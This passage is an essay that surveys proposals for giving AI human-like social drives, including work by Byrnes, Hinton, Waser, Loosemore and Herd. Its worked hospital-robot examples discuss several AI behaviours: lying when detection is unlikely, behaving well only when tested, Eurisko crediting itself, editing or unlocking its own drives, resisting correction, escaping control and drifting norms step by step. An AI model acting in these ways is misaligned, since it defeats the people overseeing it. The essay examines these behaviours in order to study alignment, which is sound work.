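Installing the drives in the top row would take three steps. First, the AI needs concepts of human emotions that its reward code can read. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI form these concepts by watching people, then having programmers look inside the network and label them. Second, the AI has to apply the concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person, which detectors for faces and speech could encourage. Third, those thoughts have to trigger reward. Videos of people could be enough for sympathy rewards, but approval rewards require live conversation, because the people in a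 video aren't thinking about the AI. The programmers could choose whose approval counts.

Nobody has built this system. Byrnes bases his case for it on his theory of the brain and on everyday observation. He asks readers to scrutinise the ideas, which are partly new to him too.

### Why sympathy is not enough

On its own, Sympathy Reward gives an AI the single aim of making people feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. Byrnes thinks a very powerful AI with this aim might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace people with matter arranged to feel only bliss. It would pursue its aim as ruthlessly as a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips.

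Suppose the hospital robot can give medicines, and a bored patient has refused a strong sedative. Her comfort is 1 when she is awake and would be 5 under the sedative. A robot with only sympathy would sedate her. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to push the other way, because it leads people to respect one another's preferences. If her disapproval costs the robot 6 points, and w is the weight of its sympathy, the two options score

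- sedating her: 5w − 6
- leaving her alone: w

The robot leaves her alone as long as w is below 1.5. Byrnes argues in general terms that a suitable setting must exist. Extremely strong sympathy overrides every other motive and extremely weak sympathy has no effect, so some strength in between should influence behavior without dominating it, though he admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

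The right value of w may also change. If a new drug would raise the patient's comfort to 50, the robot sedates her whenever w is above about 0.12. A weight that was safe when the designer chose it could therefore become unsafe if the AI keeps inventing stronger pleasures, unless people's disapproval counts for more as the stakes rise. If the robot measures the patient's disapproval after giving her the drug, it could also choose a drug that makes her grateful.

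### From approval to pride and honesty

Approval Reward alone can also go wrong, since an AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes approval will lead to pride, as he thinks it does in people. Someone who has often enjoyed a friend's approval begins to enjoy imagining it when the friend is absent, and eventually takes pleasure in being the sort of person the friend would admire. The imagined judge needn't exist; Byrnes points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. This kind of pride comes from the act itself, so manipulating an audience doesn't produce it.

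Byrnes describes two ways a person comes to take pride in something. In the "person-first" pathway, a man may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires are connoisseurs. In the "desire-first" pathway, he may already love wine, which leads him to admire others who love it and then to want to be like them.

The first pathway is risky for an AI. Suppose the hospital robot wants the approval of a nurse, Ruth. She approves when it is honest, but also when it only seems honest, and every reward it receives comes when she looks pleased. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to make a good impression before it learns to be good, because the impression it makes predicts approval more directly.

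Byrnes prefers the second pathway, and would start from a dislike of confusion. Any capable agent tries to avoid confusion when it gets in the way of a goal. But if an AI also enjoyed understanding for its own sake, it might admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. He is still unsure about one step, a kind of cross-talk between one's own excitement and thoughts about other people. He first thought it depended on mistakenly assuming that others share one's interests, which would be a weak foundation because an intelligent AI would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards a mechanism that involves no false belief.

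He concedes that the plan looks convoluted, and that no one who knew about algorithms but nothing about people would propose it. That might mean it will break under new conditions, or that researchers haven't yet found the simpler principle behind it.

### Who counts as a person

A social drive also has to respond to the right beings. Byrnes worries about an AI that is as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, and about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

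A hospital robot on a children's ward could care about objects as if they were people and also fail to care about a child. Suppose its sympathy for anything is proportional to how strongly its face detector responds. Twelve children each score 1 and thirty soft toys each score 0.2, while another child, whose oxygen mask hides most of her face, scores 0.15. The toys then receive about a third of the robot's concern. If the designer excludes everything that scores below 0.3, the robot will stop caring about the girl as well as the toys.

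People have inborn detectors for faces, speech sounds, ways of walking and soft touch. Byrnes thinks these reliably produce concern for family members and reliably fail to produce it for bacteria, with a lot of variation in between. Someone may not care about bees until their friends do. Motives also affect whom people care about. Since it hurts to sympathise with someone who is suffering, people have an incentive to stop seeing that person as someone who matters. The robot would have a similar incentive to turn its camera away from a patient in pain. A designer could remove some of this incentive by making the robot's reward depend on its best estimate of the patient's state, whether or not it is looking, but the robot might still learn to avoid finding out how the patient is.

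### Whether good conduct depends on getting caught

Byrnes deliberated for a long time over a second problem, which he presents as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts with people's desire for prestige, then turns to Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

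Suppose the robot left some blood samples in a warm corridor, and lying about it would spare it 0.4 points of disapproval. If being caught costs 20 points and the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost of lying is 1 point, so the robot tells the truth. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the cost is only 0.02, and it lies. Pride would add a cost that doesn't depend on detection:

cost of lying = chance of being caught × 20 + cost to pride

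With a cost to pride of 0.5, the robot tells the truth about the samples even if nobody can ever find out.

The optimist says that this second term is the important one. Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them and is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, annoying people should bother him more than being caught in a lie they didn't mind. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional real approval and real shame to sustain it. People start to behave badly when they are isolated and when they have unchecked power over others.

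The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is unconvincing because Lee's government detained opponents for years without trial. The optimist also suggests that the need for contact may depend on a brain setting that a programmer could change. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives do persist despite extreme differences in power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way, so he cares a lot about how pride develops. A fixed penalty to pride can also be too small. A penalty of 0.5 would not stop the robot from telling a lie that gained it 10 points.

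In a second exchange, the pessimist worries that sympathy will slowly override pride. An AI that wanted universal bliss but also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted it. The optimist replies that an AI proud of its integrity could notice this pattern and object to it. The pessimist complains that the optimist describes pride as indifferent to consequences when that sounds safe and as far-sighted when that is convenient. The optimist's best answer is that people judge themselves by the whole story of their lives, which includes both treating others well today and helping to bring about a good future. Neither side wins, and Byrnes thinks that balancing sympathy and pride is hard but possible in principle. He treats the question of how much an AI's values should be free to change as a separate dilemma.

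### The disagreeable nerd

Byrnes tentatively favours an AI with the character of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not alter them. It would work out how humanity might protect itself from dangerous AI, and tell people what it found, including what they didn't want to hear.

He prefers this to a helpful assistant because helpfulness tends to reward winning people's approval. An AI that wants immediate approval flatters people, and one that wants eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Even an AI that takes pride in being helpful may copy the ordinary human idea of a helpful person as someone who agrees to disagree. If a doctor insisted that the warm blood samples were fine, a polite robot would mention its concern once, while the nerd would keep pressing.

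Byrnes also considered an AI that would solve the problem itself, without waiting for people to agree. It would deal with the danger more reliably, but he expects it to escape human control, and the whole future would then depend on its idea of what is good. The nerd could become such an AI if it cared too much about the future, but if it cared too little, it wouldn't concentrate on what matters. People might also not believe the nerd. Byrnes writes that he hates the nerd plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse.

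Byrnes knows he is proposing an AI with his own temperament. His familiarity with it makes the AI's faults easier to foresee, but may also lead him to overlook them. One objection in discussion was that the truth-seeking people he has in mind may unconsciously be seeking status, so an AI that copied their motives would be less honest than it seemed. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes stand by a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Such cases show that pride can outweigh the desire for status, but not how often it does.

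### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a similar proposal, telling a conference in Las Vegas that AI should have "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any intelligent AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. He thinks people won't be able to dominate machines much smarter than themselves, so he looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby and its mother. He said that AI would replace people if it didn't parent them.

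Hinton explained the idea at more length in an interview that Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. He thinks an AI with similar instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers, he argues, would refuse to have their instincts switched off, because they know the baby would suffer. If one of these AIs turned against people, the others might restrain it.

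The point about rewriting code is the strongest part of his case. An agent that already cares about people has a reason to reject any change that would make it care less. But an AI with a bad version of the drive, such as one that cared about people's smiles or their bliss, would refuse to be corrected for the same reason.

Hinton has not specified a mechanism. In the interview he said only that "we figure out how to build in very strong maternal instincts". He recommended choosing training data more carefully, for instance by leaving out the diaries of serial killers, but said this wouldn't solve the whole problem. At a Toronto conference in 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". Hibbard, who used the same image of a mother 23 years earlier, did specify a reward signal, and Byrnes at least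 describes which parts someone would have to build.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of present AI systems "is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal they are given. Hinton again used the example of a mother and baby at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. This is a problem for his own proposal, because a machine that pretended to have maternal instincts would pass the same tests as one that had them.

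In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* (2025), Harrison Dupré doubts that a maternal instinct exists in the sense Hinton needs. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and attachment often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea that every woman has a selflessness ready to switch on. This is a fair criticism of the word "instinct", but it is less damaging to the engineering idea, because a built-in drive can need experience to develop. In 1967 Jay Rosenblatt found that female rats that had never been pregnant, and even males, began to care for pups after about a week with them. A designer who wanted the same result in an AI agent would have to supply the experience as well as the drive.

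Other AI researchers questioned the relationship Hinton has in mind. Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same Las Vegas conference, told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic, writing on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea: AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within hard-wired guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans.

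Li's concern seems the more serious one. A good mother often overrules her baby, because the baby doesn't know what is good for it. An AI that felt this way about adults might sedate the bored patient or take away her cigarettes because it cared about her. In Byrnes's terms, maternal care is mostly sympathy, and the desire for approval that might restrain it is weak, since few mothers are ashamed of what a baby thinks of them. Hinton wants the AI to help people realise their potential, which would rule out sedating the patient, but someone would have to build in that goal too.

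### Do people show that social drives work?

Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people can't, there is no hope either way. Hinton bases his argument on mothers in particular. Both arguments depend on how well social drives restrain people, especially those with power over others.

Mothers are less reliable than Hinton suggests. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes how huge numbers of European mothers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries left their babies at foundling homes, where most of the babies died. Hrdy argues that a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, including how much help she has. An AI's circumstances would also change, in ways its designer couldn't test beforehand.

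Approval can make people cruel when it comes from the wrong group. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, in which the men shot about 1,500 Jews, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at once, though others found ways to drop out later. One reason Browning gives is that the men didn't want to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades. Removing Schadenfreude Reward would not have been enough to stop them, because many were disgusted by what they were doing.

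It takes very little to trigger favouritism. Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) told schoolboys they were grouped by their taste in paintings, but actually grouped them at random. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, whom they couldn't identify, and often accepted a smaller sum for that group if it meant a bigger lead over the other. People also avoid learning whether they are hurting others. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), 74 per cent of volunteers gave up a dollar so that a stranger would get five dollars instead of one. When volunteers had to click a button to see what the stranger would get, 44 per cent didn't click.

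Power seems to make people more selfish. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had volunteer leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice more often enriched themselves at the group's expense.

Most people, though, behave decently most of the time, even when nobody is watching. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately rolled a die, or did something similar, and were paid according to what they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, yet on average people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The results best fitted the explanation that people want both to be honest and to look honest, which is close to Byrnes's pride and approval. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at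 banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money.

These results are good evidence against the pessimist's claim that honesty is only fear of getting caught. They are much weaker evidence about how a superintelligent AI would behave, because the sums were small and the volunteers had spent their lives among people who could punish them. Human societies also don't need everyone to be good, because people with different characters rarely all give in to the same temptation at once, as robots running the same program might.

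But a designer doesn't have to copy the average person. The few policemen who stepped forward presumably had the same basic drives as the men who stayed in line, perhaps in different strengths. Byrnes wants to study this kind of variation next, by connecting research on personality to his theory of inborn drives. He thinks genes do for people roughly what source code would do for an AI. He also thinks a designer needs to know which settings lead to which adult characters, though he acknowledges that nobody has a theory of this yet.

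## Settling conflicts between drives and reasoning

Suppose the hospital robot is halfway up the ramp outside radiology, carrying blood for an urgent transfusion, when its motor reaches 82 °C. Its planner predicts a peak of 86 °C, below the point where damage begins, and recommends continuing, but its fear of heat biases it towards stopping. The designer needs an arbitration rule for conflicts between the robot's drives and its reasoning. She also has to consider whether a planner that is repeatedly overruled might try to remove the fear.

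### Giving one side the last word

The simplest rule gives one side a veto. Its effect depends on how often each side is right when they disagree, which can be very different from how often each is right overall. Suppose the planner correctly judges whether a climb is safe 99 per cent of the time, the fear does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the planner is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95 per cent of cases, and only the fear is right in 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95 per cent. The planner is therefore right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements.

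The fear should still have the veto if ignoring a correct warning is more than 5.2 times as harmful as obeying a false one. On an ordinary delivery it probably is, because a burnt-out motor is much worse than a short delay. With the transfusion on board, the delay may be worse. The calculation also assumes that the planner and the fear make errors independently. If both rely on one faulty temperature sensor, they will be wrong together and no arbitration rule will help.

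A planner with a veto can dismiss an outdated fear, for example after engineers fit a tougher motor, but it can also dismiss a correct one. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, worries about the same problem in people. He describes the human moral sense as a set of built-in rules that reasoning can override, sometimes wisely and sometimes deceitfully. He also cites a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved more for arguing with others than for making good decisions. He thinks consequences are what ultimately matter, but that nobody can predict them reliably enough to do without rules. He therefore wants an artificial agent to have emotions that can overrule any calculation.

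Emotions can also corrupt the reasoning they are supposed to restrain. Waser, for example, accuses Yudkowsky, who wants AI to put human needs first, of letting fear co-opt his reasoning and override morality. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it suggests that letting emotions overrule reasoning is safe only if they are the right emotions.

### Letting drives choose the goal

Drives and reasoning would conflict less if they had different roles. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that people alternate between selecting a goal and pursuing it. While selecting a goal, they weigh costs and benefits carefully, and needs such as hunger influence their choice. Once they have committed to a goal, they judge what is worthwhile mainly by whether it brings them closer to that goal, and they mostly reason about how to achieve it.

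O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), describes how selection might work in the brain. Separate areas represent the outcome, the plan, and whether the outcome is worth the effort. They influence one another until they settle on a proposal. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia then respond with "Go" or "NoGo", depending on what has been rewarded before. After a NoGo, the process starts again with a new proposal. The brain considers one proposal at a time because otherwise a judgement such as "too much effort" might attach to the wrong plan. If the hospital robot's battery is low, "deliver to Ward 6" might get a NoGo, and "go to the charger" would then get a Go.

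O'Reilly uses the two phases to explain procrastination. People judge a tedious task strictly before they start it, but often find it bearable once they have begun. They can also spend hours on a game they would not have chosen after careful thought, because each small advance is rewarding.

The robot could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it earns 1 point for each corridor it completes on the way to a ward, and the patient goes home when the robot has four corridors left. The delivery is now worthless, but the robot can still earn 4 points by finishing it. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that constantly reconsidering a decision is wasteful, and that a persistent lack of progress eventually makes people give up, usually on the plan first and only later on the goal. That safeguard wouldn't help here, because the robot is still making progress toward the ward. The designer would need a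 separate signal that cancels the goal when the reason for it disappears.

The theory draws on a lot of neuroscience, but much of its argument for the two phases comes from everyday experience, such as the difficulty of abandoning a game of solitaire. O'Reilly's group also simulated a rat that chose between meat, water, sugar and vegetables according to what its body lacked. The simulation shows that this kind of goal selection can work in a simple world. It doesn't show that separating the phases makes an agent safer, and O'Reilly says the tunnel vision of being engaged in a goal leads people to neglect other important needs.

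### Letting many weak constraints settle together

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore outlines a kind of system in which neither drives nor reasoning has to win. In this system, which he calls "swarm relaxation", many small elements repeatedly adjust to one another to satisfy weak constraints, until the whole system settles. Motivation works the same way as thought, so no single goal statement determines what the system does.

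Suppose the robot's heat sensor reads 95 °C although the robot has been parked for an hour. It has to settle both what to believe and what to do, under four constraints:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads 95 °C, so the motor is hot | 2 |
| The robot has been parked for an hour, so the motor is cool | 3 |
| If the motor is hot, stay put | 4 |
| A ward is waiting, so drive | 1 |

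The robot adds up the weights of the constraints each possible outcome breaks and picks the outcome with the lowest total. "The motor is hot, so stay" breaks the second and fourth, for a total of 4. "The motor is cool, so drive" breaks only the first, for a total of 2, so the robot drives. If it had just climbed the ramp, the constraint about being parked would not apply. The total would then be 1 for staying and 2 for driving, so the robot would stay. The same sensor reading leads to different actions in different contexts, without anyone having to write a rule for faulty sensors.

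The method can also produce wishful thinking. Suppose the robot has just climbed the ramp, but the ward's request is urgent and has a weight of 3. Believing that the motor is hot and staying now carries a penalty of 3, while believing that it is cool and driving still carries a penalty of 2. The robot therefore concludes that its motor is cool because the delivery is urgent. People do something similar when they want a conclusion to be true. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot settle its beliefs about the motor before the delivery request can influence anything.

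The rules respond differently to a fault in a drive and a fault in a plan:

| Arbitration rule | The heat sensor is stuck at 95 °C | The planner underestimates the heat of a climb |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning can veto drives | The robot drives if the planner spots the fault | The motor may burn out |
| Drives can veto reasoning | The robot stops for nothing | The robot stops in time |
| Drives choose the goal, and reasoning pursues it | The robot tries to cool down until it gives up | The robot keeps climbing unless an alarm interrupts |
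| Weak constraints settle together | The robot drives if enough other evidence says the motor is cool | The robot stops if the warning outweighs the delivery |

A designer can use different rules for different cases. She might let warnings of contact with a person override everything, let the planner overrule a mild dislike of ramps, and use weak constraints to interpret a strange sensor reading.

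### Emotions the agent cannot edit

A drive's veto is useless if the agent can delete the drive. The robot's fear of the blind corner, for instance, is a bias added to the score for moving on, separate from the planner's estimate of what moving on is worth. By the planner's estimates, stopping at the corner loses 0.4 points on an ordinary trip, or 20 points a day at 50 trips. A planner that could rewrite the robot's code would therefore treat the bias as a fault and have good reason to remove it.

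Waser argues that people avoid much of this problem because they can't edit their emotions. People can't simply switch off guilt and shame, which is partly why these emotions restrain greed and addiction. He wants artificial agents to have moral emotions with the same protection. He takes the purpose of these emotions from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines morality by what it does, which is to regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. This adds detail to the hierarchy Waser proposed in 2010, which had an unchanging goal at the top and reflexive emotions at the bottom.

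Waser would turn the purpose into numbers by scoring each action on how it affects things that nearly everyone needs, such as survival, community and the ability to improve oneself. When the agent can't predict the consequences of a particular action, it could use the average score for that kind of action. If blocking a lift doorway sets other people back by 3 points on average, the robot can count it as a loss of 3 even when it can't see who is waiting. Waser also wants an unusual emotional rule that no agent should want to be without equals, because he thinks a being of unmatched power would cause its community more problems than benefits.

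His evidence for locking the emotions is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb for making discoveries and rated the worth of each one, up to a maximum of 999. One of the first rules it invented rose almost to the top. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing to earn its rating. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

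This was hard to prevent because the rules could access all of Eurisko's code and so could have altered any safeguard. Lenat's team finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated, but by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

Eurisko is good evidence that a program can end up cheating without anyone designing it to, just by keeping whatever scores well. It is weaker evidence that locking code against edits will prevent cheating, because protected code can still receive false information. A robot that can't edit its fear of heat might learn to stop where a cold draught hits the sensor, which then reads 70 °C while the motor is at 90 °C. A more capable agent might persuade an engineer to unlock the code, or build another robot without the fear.

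Yudkowsky argued that sealing off an AI's goals would not work in the long term. He preferred to give the AI one supreme goal, friendliness, from which all its other goals would follow, so that it would want to stay friendly. Waser objects that such a goal might contradict itself, or that an accident or an attacker might replace it. Both objections seem right, so a designer would want to seal off the agent's goals and also build the agent so that it doesn't want to change them. Sealing off emotions would also preserve bad ones, so engineers need a way to change them that the agent can't use.

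### Kelley and Waser's ICOM

Waser and the software developer David Kelley later built the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a system whose choices depend on emotion instead of a hierarchy of goals. *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System* (2018) describes versions that use the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, which include joy, fear, anger and disgust.

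When they deprived the system of input, they found that it preferred any input, even pain, to none. This surprised them, but they concluded that it made sense for a creature that has to survive in the real world, and they took the resemblance to people as a sign that they were on the right track. People do sometimes behave this way. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 18 of 42 volunteers who spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts gave themselves an electric shock, although they had all said they would pay to avoid it.

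This result is discouraging for a hospital robot, because one that preferred pain to boredom might leave its cupboard at night and collide with things on purpose. The test also had little to do with Waser's main claim, since it didn't examine whether the emotions could overrule a harmful calculation or resist removal. In 2019, Kelley published tests of a version in which people supplied some of the context for the system's thinking. These included comparing it with individuals and groups on an intelligence test. He described the study as inconclusive, and the human help makes it hard to know what the emotional part contributed.

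### Whether an intelligent machine would reject an absurd goal

Loosemore thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine would correct a bad goal itself. His title refers to an imaginary AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness, and which puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. He argues that the story contradicts itself:

1. An AI that can overpower humanity must be extremely intelligent.
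2. It therefore knows that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. The programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant, and that a design error has led it to this plan.
4. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusion as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind the story the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects an AI built on this doctrine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, which would take much more context into account.

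Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). An AI may come to understand exactly what its designers meant, but its goal determines what it does with that knowledge. The designers have to write that goal early on, when they don't fully understand human values, and the AI may keep acting on their imperfect version after it understands those values better than they do. Bensinger concluded that designers must make the early system care about getting its values right, because they can't count on a later, smarter version to start caring.

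Suppose the hospital robot's goal is to have an empty list of requests. Unplugging the terminal where nurses enter requests scores 10, and making the deliveries scores 8. When the engineers protest, the robot's confidence that they wanted deliveries rises from 5 to 99 per cent. Unplugging the terminal still scores 10, because the score doesn't depend on what the engineers want.

Now suppose a second robot understands the protest equally well, but its goal is to do what the engineers want. Unplugging is worth 10 if they only want an empty list and −20 if they want deliveries, while making the deliveries is worth 8 either way. Before the protest, unplugging scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, so the robot pulls the plug. Afterwards, unplugging scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−20) = −19.7, so the robot goes back to making deliveries.

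Loosemore insists that his argument is about logical consistency and doesn't assume that an AI shares human values. But if the first robot knows it is fallible, it has a reason to check whether unplugging the terminal will really empty the list, not a reason to want something else. Bensinger's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that even the worst-designed AI would make itself safe.

Loosemore is more persuasive about a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, which is code that checks an AI's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky warned that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. The answer depends on how the designer writes the check. Rewiring the programmers is an efficient way to maximise their satisfaction, if that is the AI's goal, but it breaks a rule against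 acting without permission. This is an advantage of constraints on action over goals about outcomes, though the AI could still misinterpret what counts as permission.

### Goals that change as the agent learns

An agent can begin with good goals and lose them. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), describe four ways this could happen, two through ordinary learning and two through deliberate tampering:

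- *Motivation drift*: something that used to predict reward becomes a goal itself, as money does for people. The robot might come to seek the blue light above the charger even when it leads to no charge.
- *Representation drift*: the goal stays the same, but the agent's understanding of the words or concepts in it changes. Someone who decides that cows are pets will start to protect cows.
- *Motivation hacking*: the agent rewrites its own motivation so that its goals are easier to satisfy.
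- *Representation hacking*: the agent arranges to perceive success where there is none. An AI that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

Hard-wiring an AI's goals and never letting anything else acquire value is a defence against motivation drift, but it makes representation drift more dangerous. Herd and colleagues mention an AI built to produce diamonds. Its designers might define a diamond by how its carbon atoms connect, and the definition could fail when the AI learns about quarks and stops representing matter as atoms. Happiness is much harder to define than a diamond. They therefore answer Loosemore that an AI can't use its intelligence to improve its interpretation of a goal that programmers fixed by hand, however clever it is about everything else.

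People seem to have some protection because value spreads among their concepts. A Christian who helps the poor for religious reasons may still want to help after losing their faith, because helping has become valuable in its own right. Herd and colleagues see Loosemore's proposal as a version of this idea. If a thousand concepts each carry a little of an agent's motivation, changing ten of them should barely affect the whole. But the example of lost faith may overstate this protection. The philosopher and programmer Wei Dai has argued that losing faith is a mild change of worldview, since a world without God still contains oneself and other people. A description of the world in terms of microscopic particles would be much less familiar.

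Whether an agent would hack its own motivation depends on how it evaluates the result. Suppose the robot expects 200 points from a day of deliveries, and could rewrite its reward function to give it 1,000 points for sitting still. If it chooses whatever brings the most future reward, it will make the change. If it instead scores the predicted outcome with its present reward function, sitting still earns nothing, so it will leave the function alone.

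The same reasoning can protect a drive. Suppose the robot's reward function subtracts 2 points for each minute its motor spends above 80 °C, and the robot predicts that deleting this penalty would lead to 15 more such minutes a day. Under its present reward function, the deletion would lose it 30 points a day. This protection covers only what the present reward function includes. The planner counts the bias at the blind corner as a loss, so the same reasoning would not protect it, and a bias of that kind needs a lock more than a penalty does.

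Herd and colleagues aren't fully convinced by this defence. People can foresee the consequences of a pleasure machine and still be tempted, because the idea of a new source of pleasure already attracts them. Predicting consequences in detail also takes much more computing power than relying on learned values. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which quick learned values select the agent's thoughts, while actions such as editing its own motivation require a full prediction. But the quick values might then keep the agent from thinking about an edit's drawbacks.

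Herd and colleagues end their chapter with a dilemma. A human-like motivation system copes better with representation drift but is more exposed to motivation drift and hacking, while hard-wired goals have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They think the human-like approach may be available much sooner, but they report no experiments and don't claim to have settled the question.

### Outcomes, virtues and Byrnes's two dilemmas

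A goal about outcomes may gradually override a virtue even if nobody tampers with the agent's motives. Byrnes worries, for example, that sympathy will slowly override pride. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he compares this to a known problem, "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI that is barred from taking the direct route to its goal finds the closest route that nobody has forbidden.

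Suppose the ward sedates only patients whose distress is above 8 on a ten-point scale. Sympathy inclines the robot to sedate more patients, but its respect for the ward's norms makes it object to any proposal more than half a point from current practice. It suggests a threshold of 7.5, and the staff get used to that. It then suggests 7, then 6.5, and after twelve changes the threshold is 2, even though every proposal was within half a point of current practice at the time.

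Byrnes relies on the AI's foresight to prevent this. He argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. The designer could help by having the robot compare each proposal with the original threshold of 8. The robot would then object to the second change, but it would also object if the nurses wanted to lower the threshold because they had discovered that they were leaving patients in pain.

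This is a small-scale example of what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. If designers don't lock in an AI's present values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in prevents moral progress and makes the AI brittle when the world changes.

His "visceral reaction updating dilemma" is about whether to keep training an AI's immediate sense of good and bad on new labels. Suppose a robot learns how to react to patients' faces from nurses' ratings of distress. A new drug then relaxes the facial muscles without relieving pain. The nurses rate these patients as calm, so a robot that keeps learning from the ratings will learn to ignore their pain. Stopping this training before the drug arrived would have prevented the mistake. But the rest of the robot's network would have kept learning,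 and the pattern that once represented a grimace might later represent something else, causing the frozen reaction to respond to the wrong things.

Byrnes kept rejecting each approach because of one half of a dilemma, then rejecting the alternative because of the other half. He eventually decided that this could not be an argument against AI alignment in particular, since human societies face the same dilemmas. If he has to choose, he leans toward continuing to update the reactions and leaving values open to change, as people do now. He would trust the AI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He would also have it think about dangerous technologies before anyone builds them, which postpones some of the changes that could upset its values. He admits that philosophical reasoning alone could still upset its values.

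Byrnes says his plans should be stable under self-modification if they work at all, but that he hasn't thought about this very carefully. Stability would also protect bad values, as with the maternal instincts Hinton proposes, so the good values have to be in place first.

### A drive without a reasoner

In current AI agents, persistence comes mostly from the schedules, retries and stopping rules that programmers write around a language model. In *Artificial Id* (September 2026), Shkolnikov proposes moving part of this control into a separate component, the "id", which would adapt to its surroundings. As in other drive-based designs, the id would influence which activities the agent continues, stops or changes, and a general reasoning model, the "ego", would work out how to carry them out. He borrows Freud's terms only as labels for these functions.

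Shkolnikov's experiment tested whether such a drive can develop in something too simple to reason. A formula with at most 20 adjustable numbers controlled a simulated "bacteria bot" as it moved around a Petri dish, along with a weak push toward a rough estimate of where the food was. Each controller had a limited lifetime that ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over its body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stayed near food lasted longer and left more copies. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition three times.

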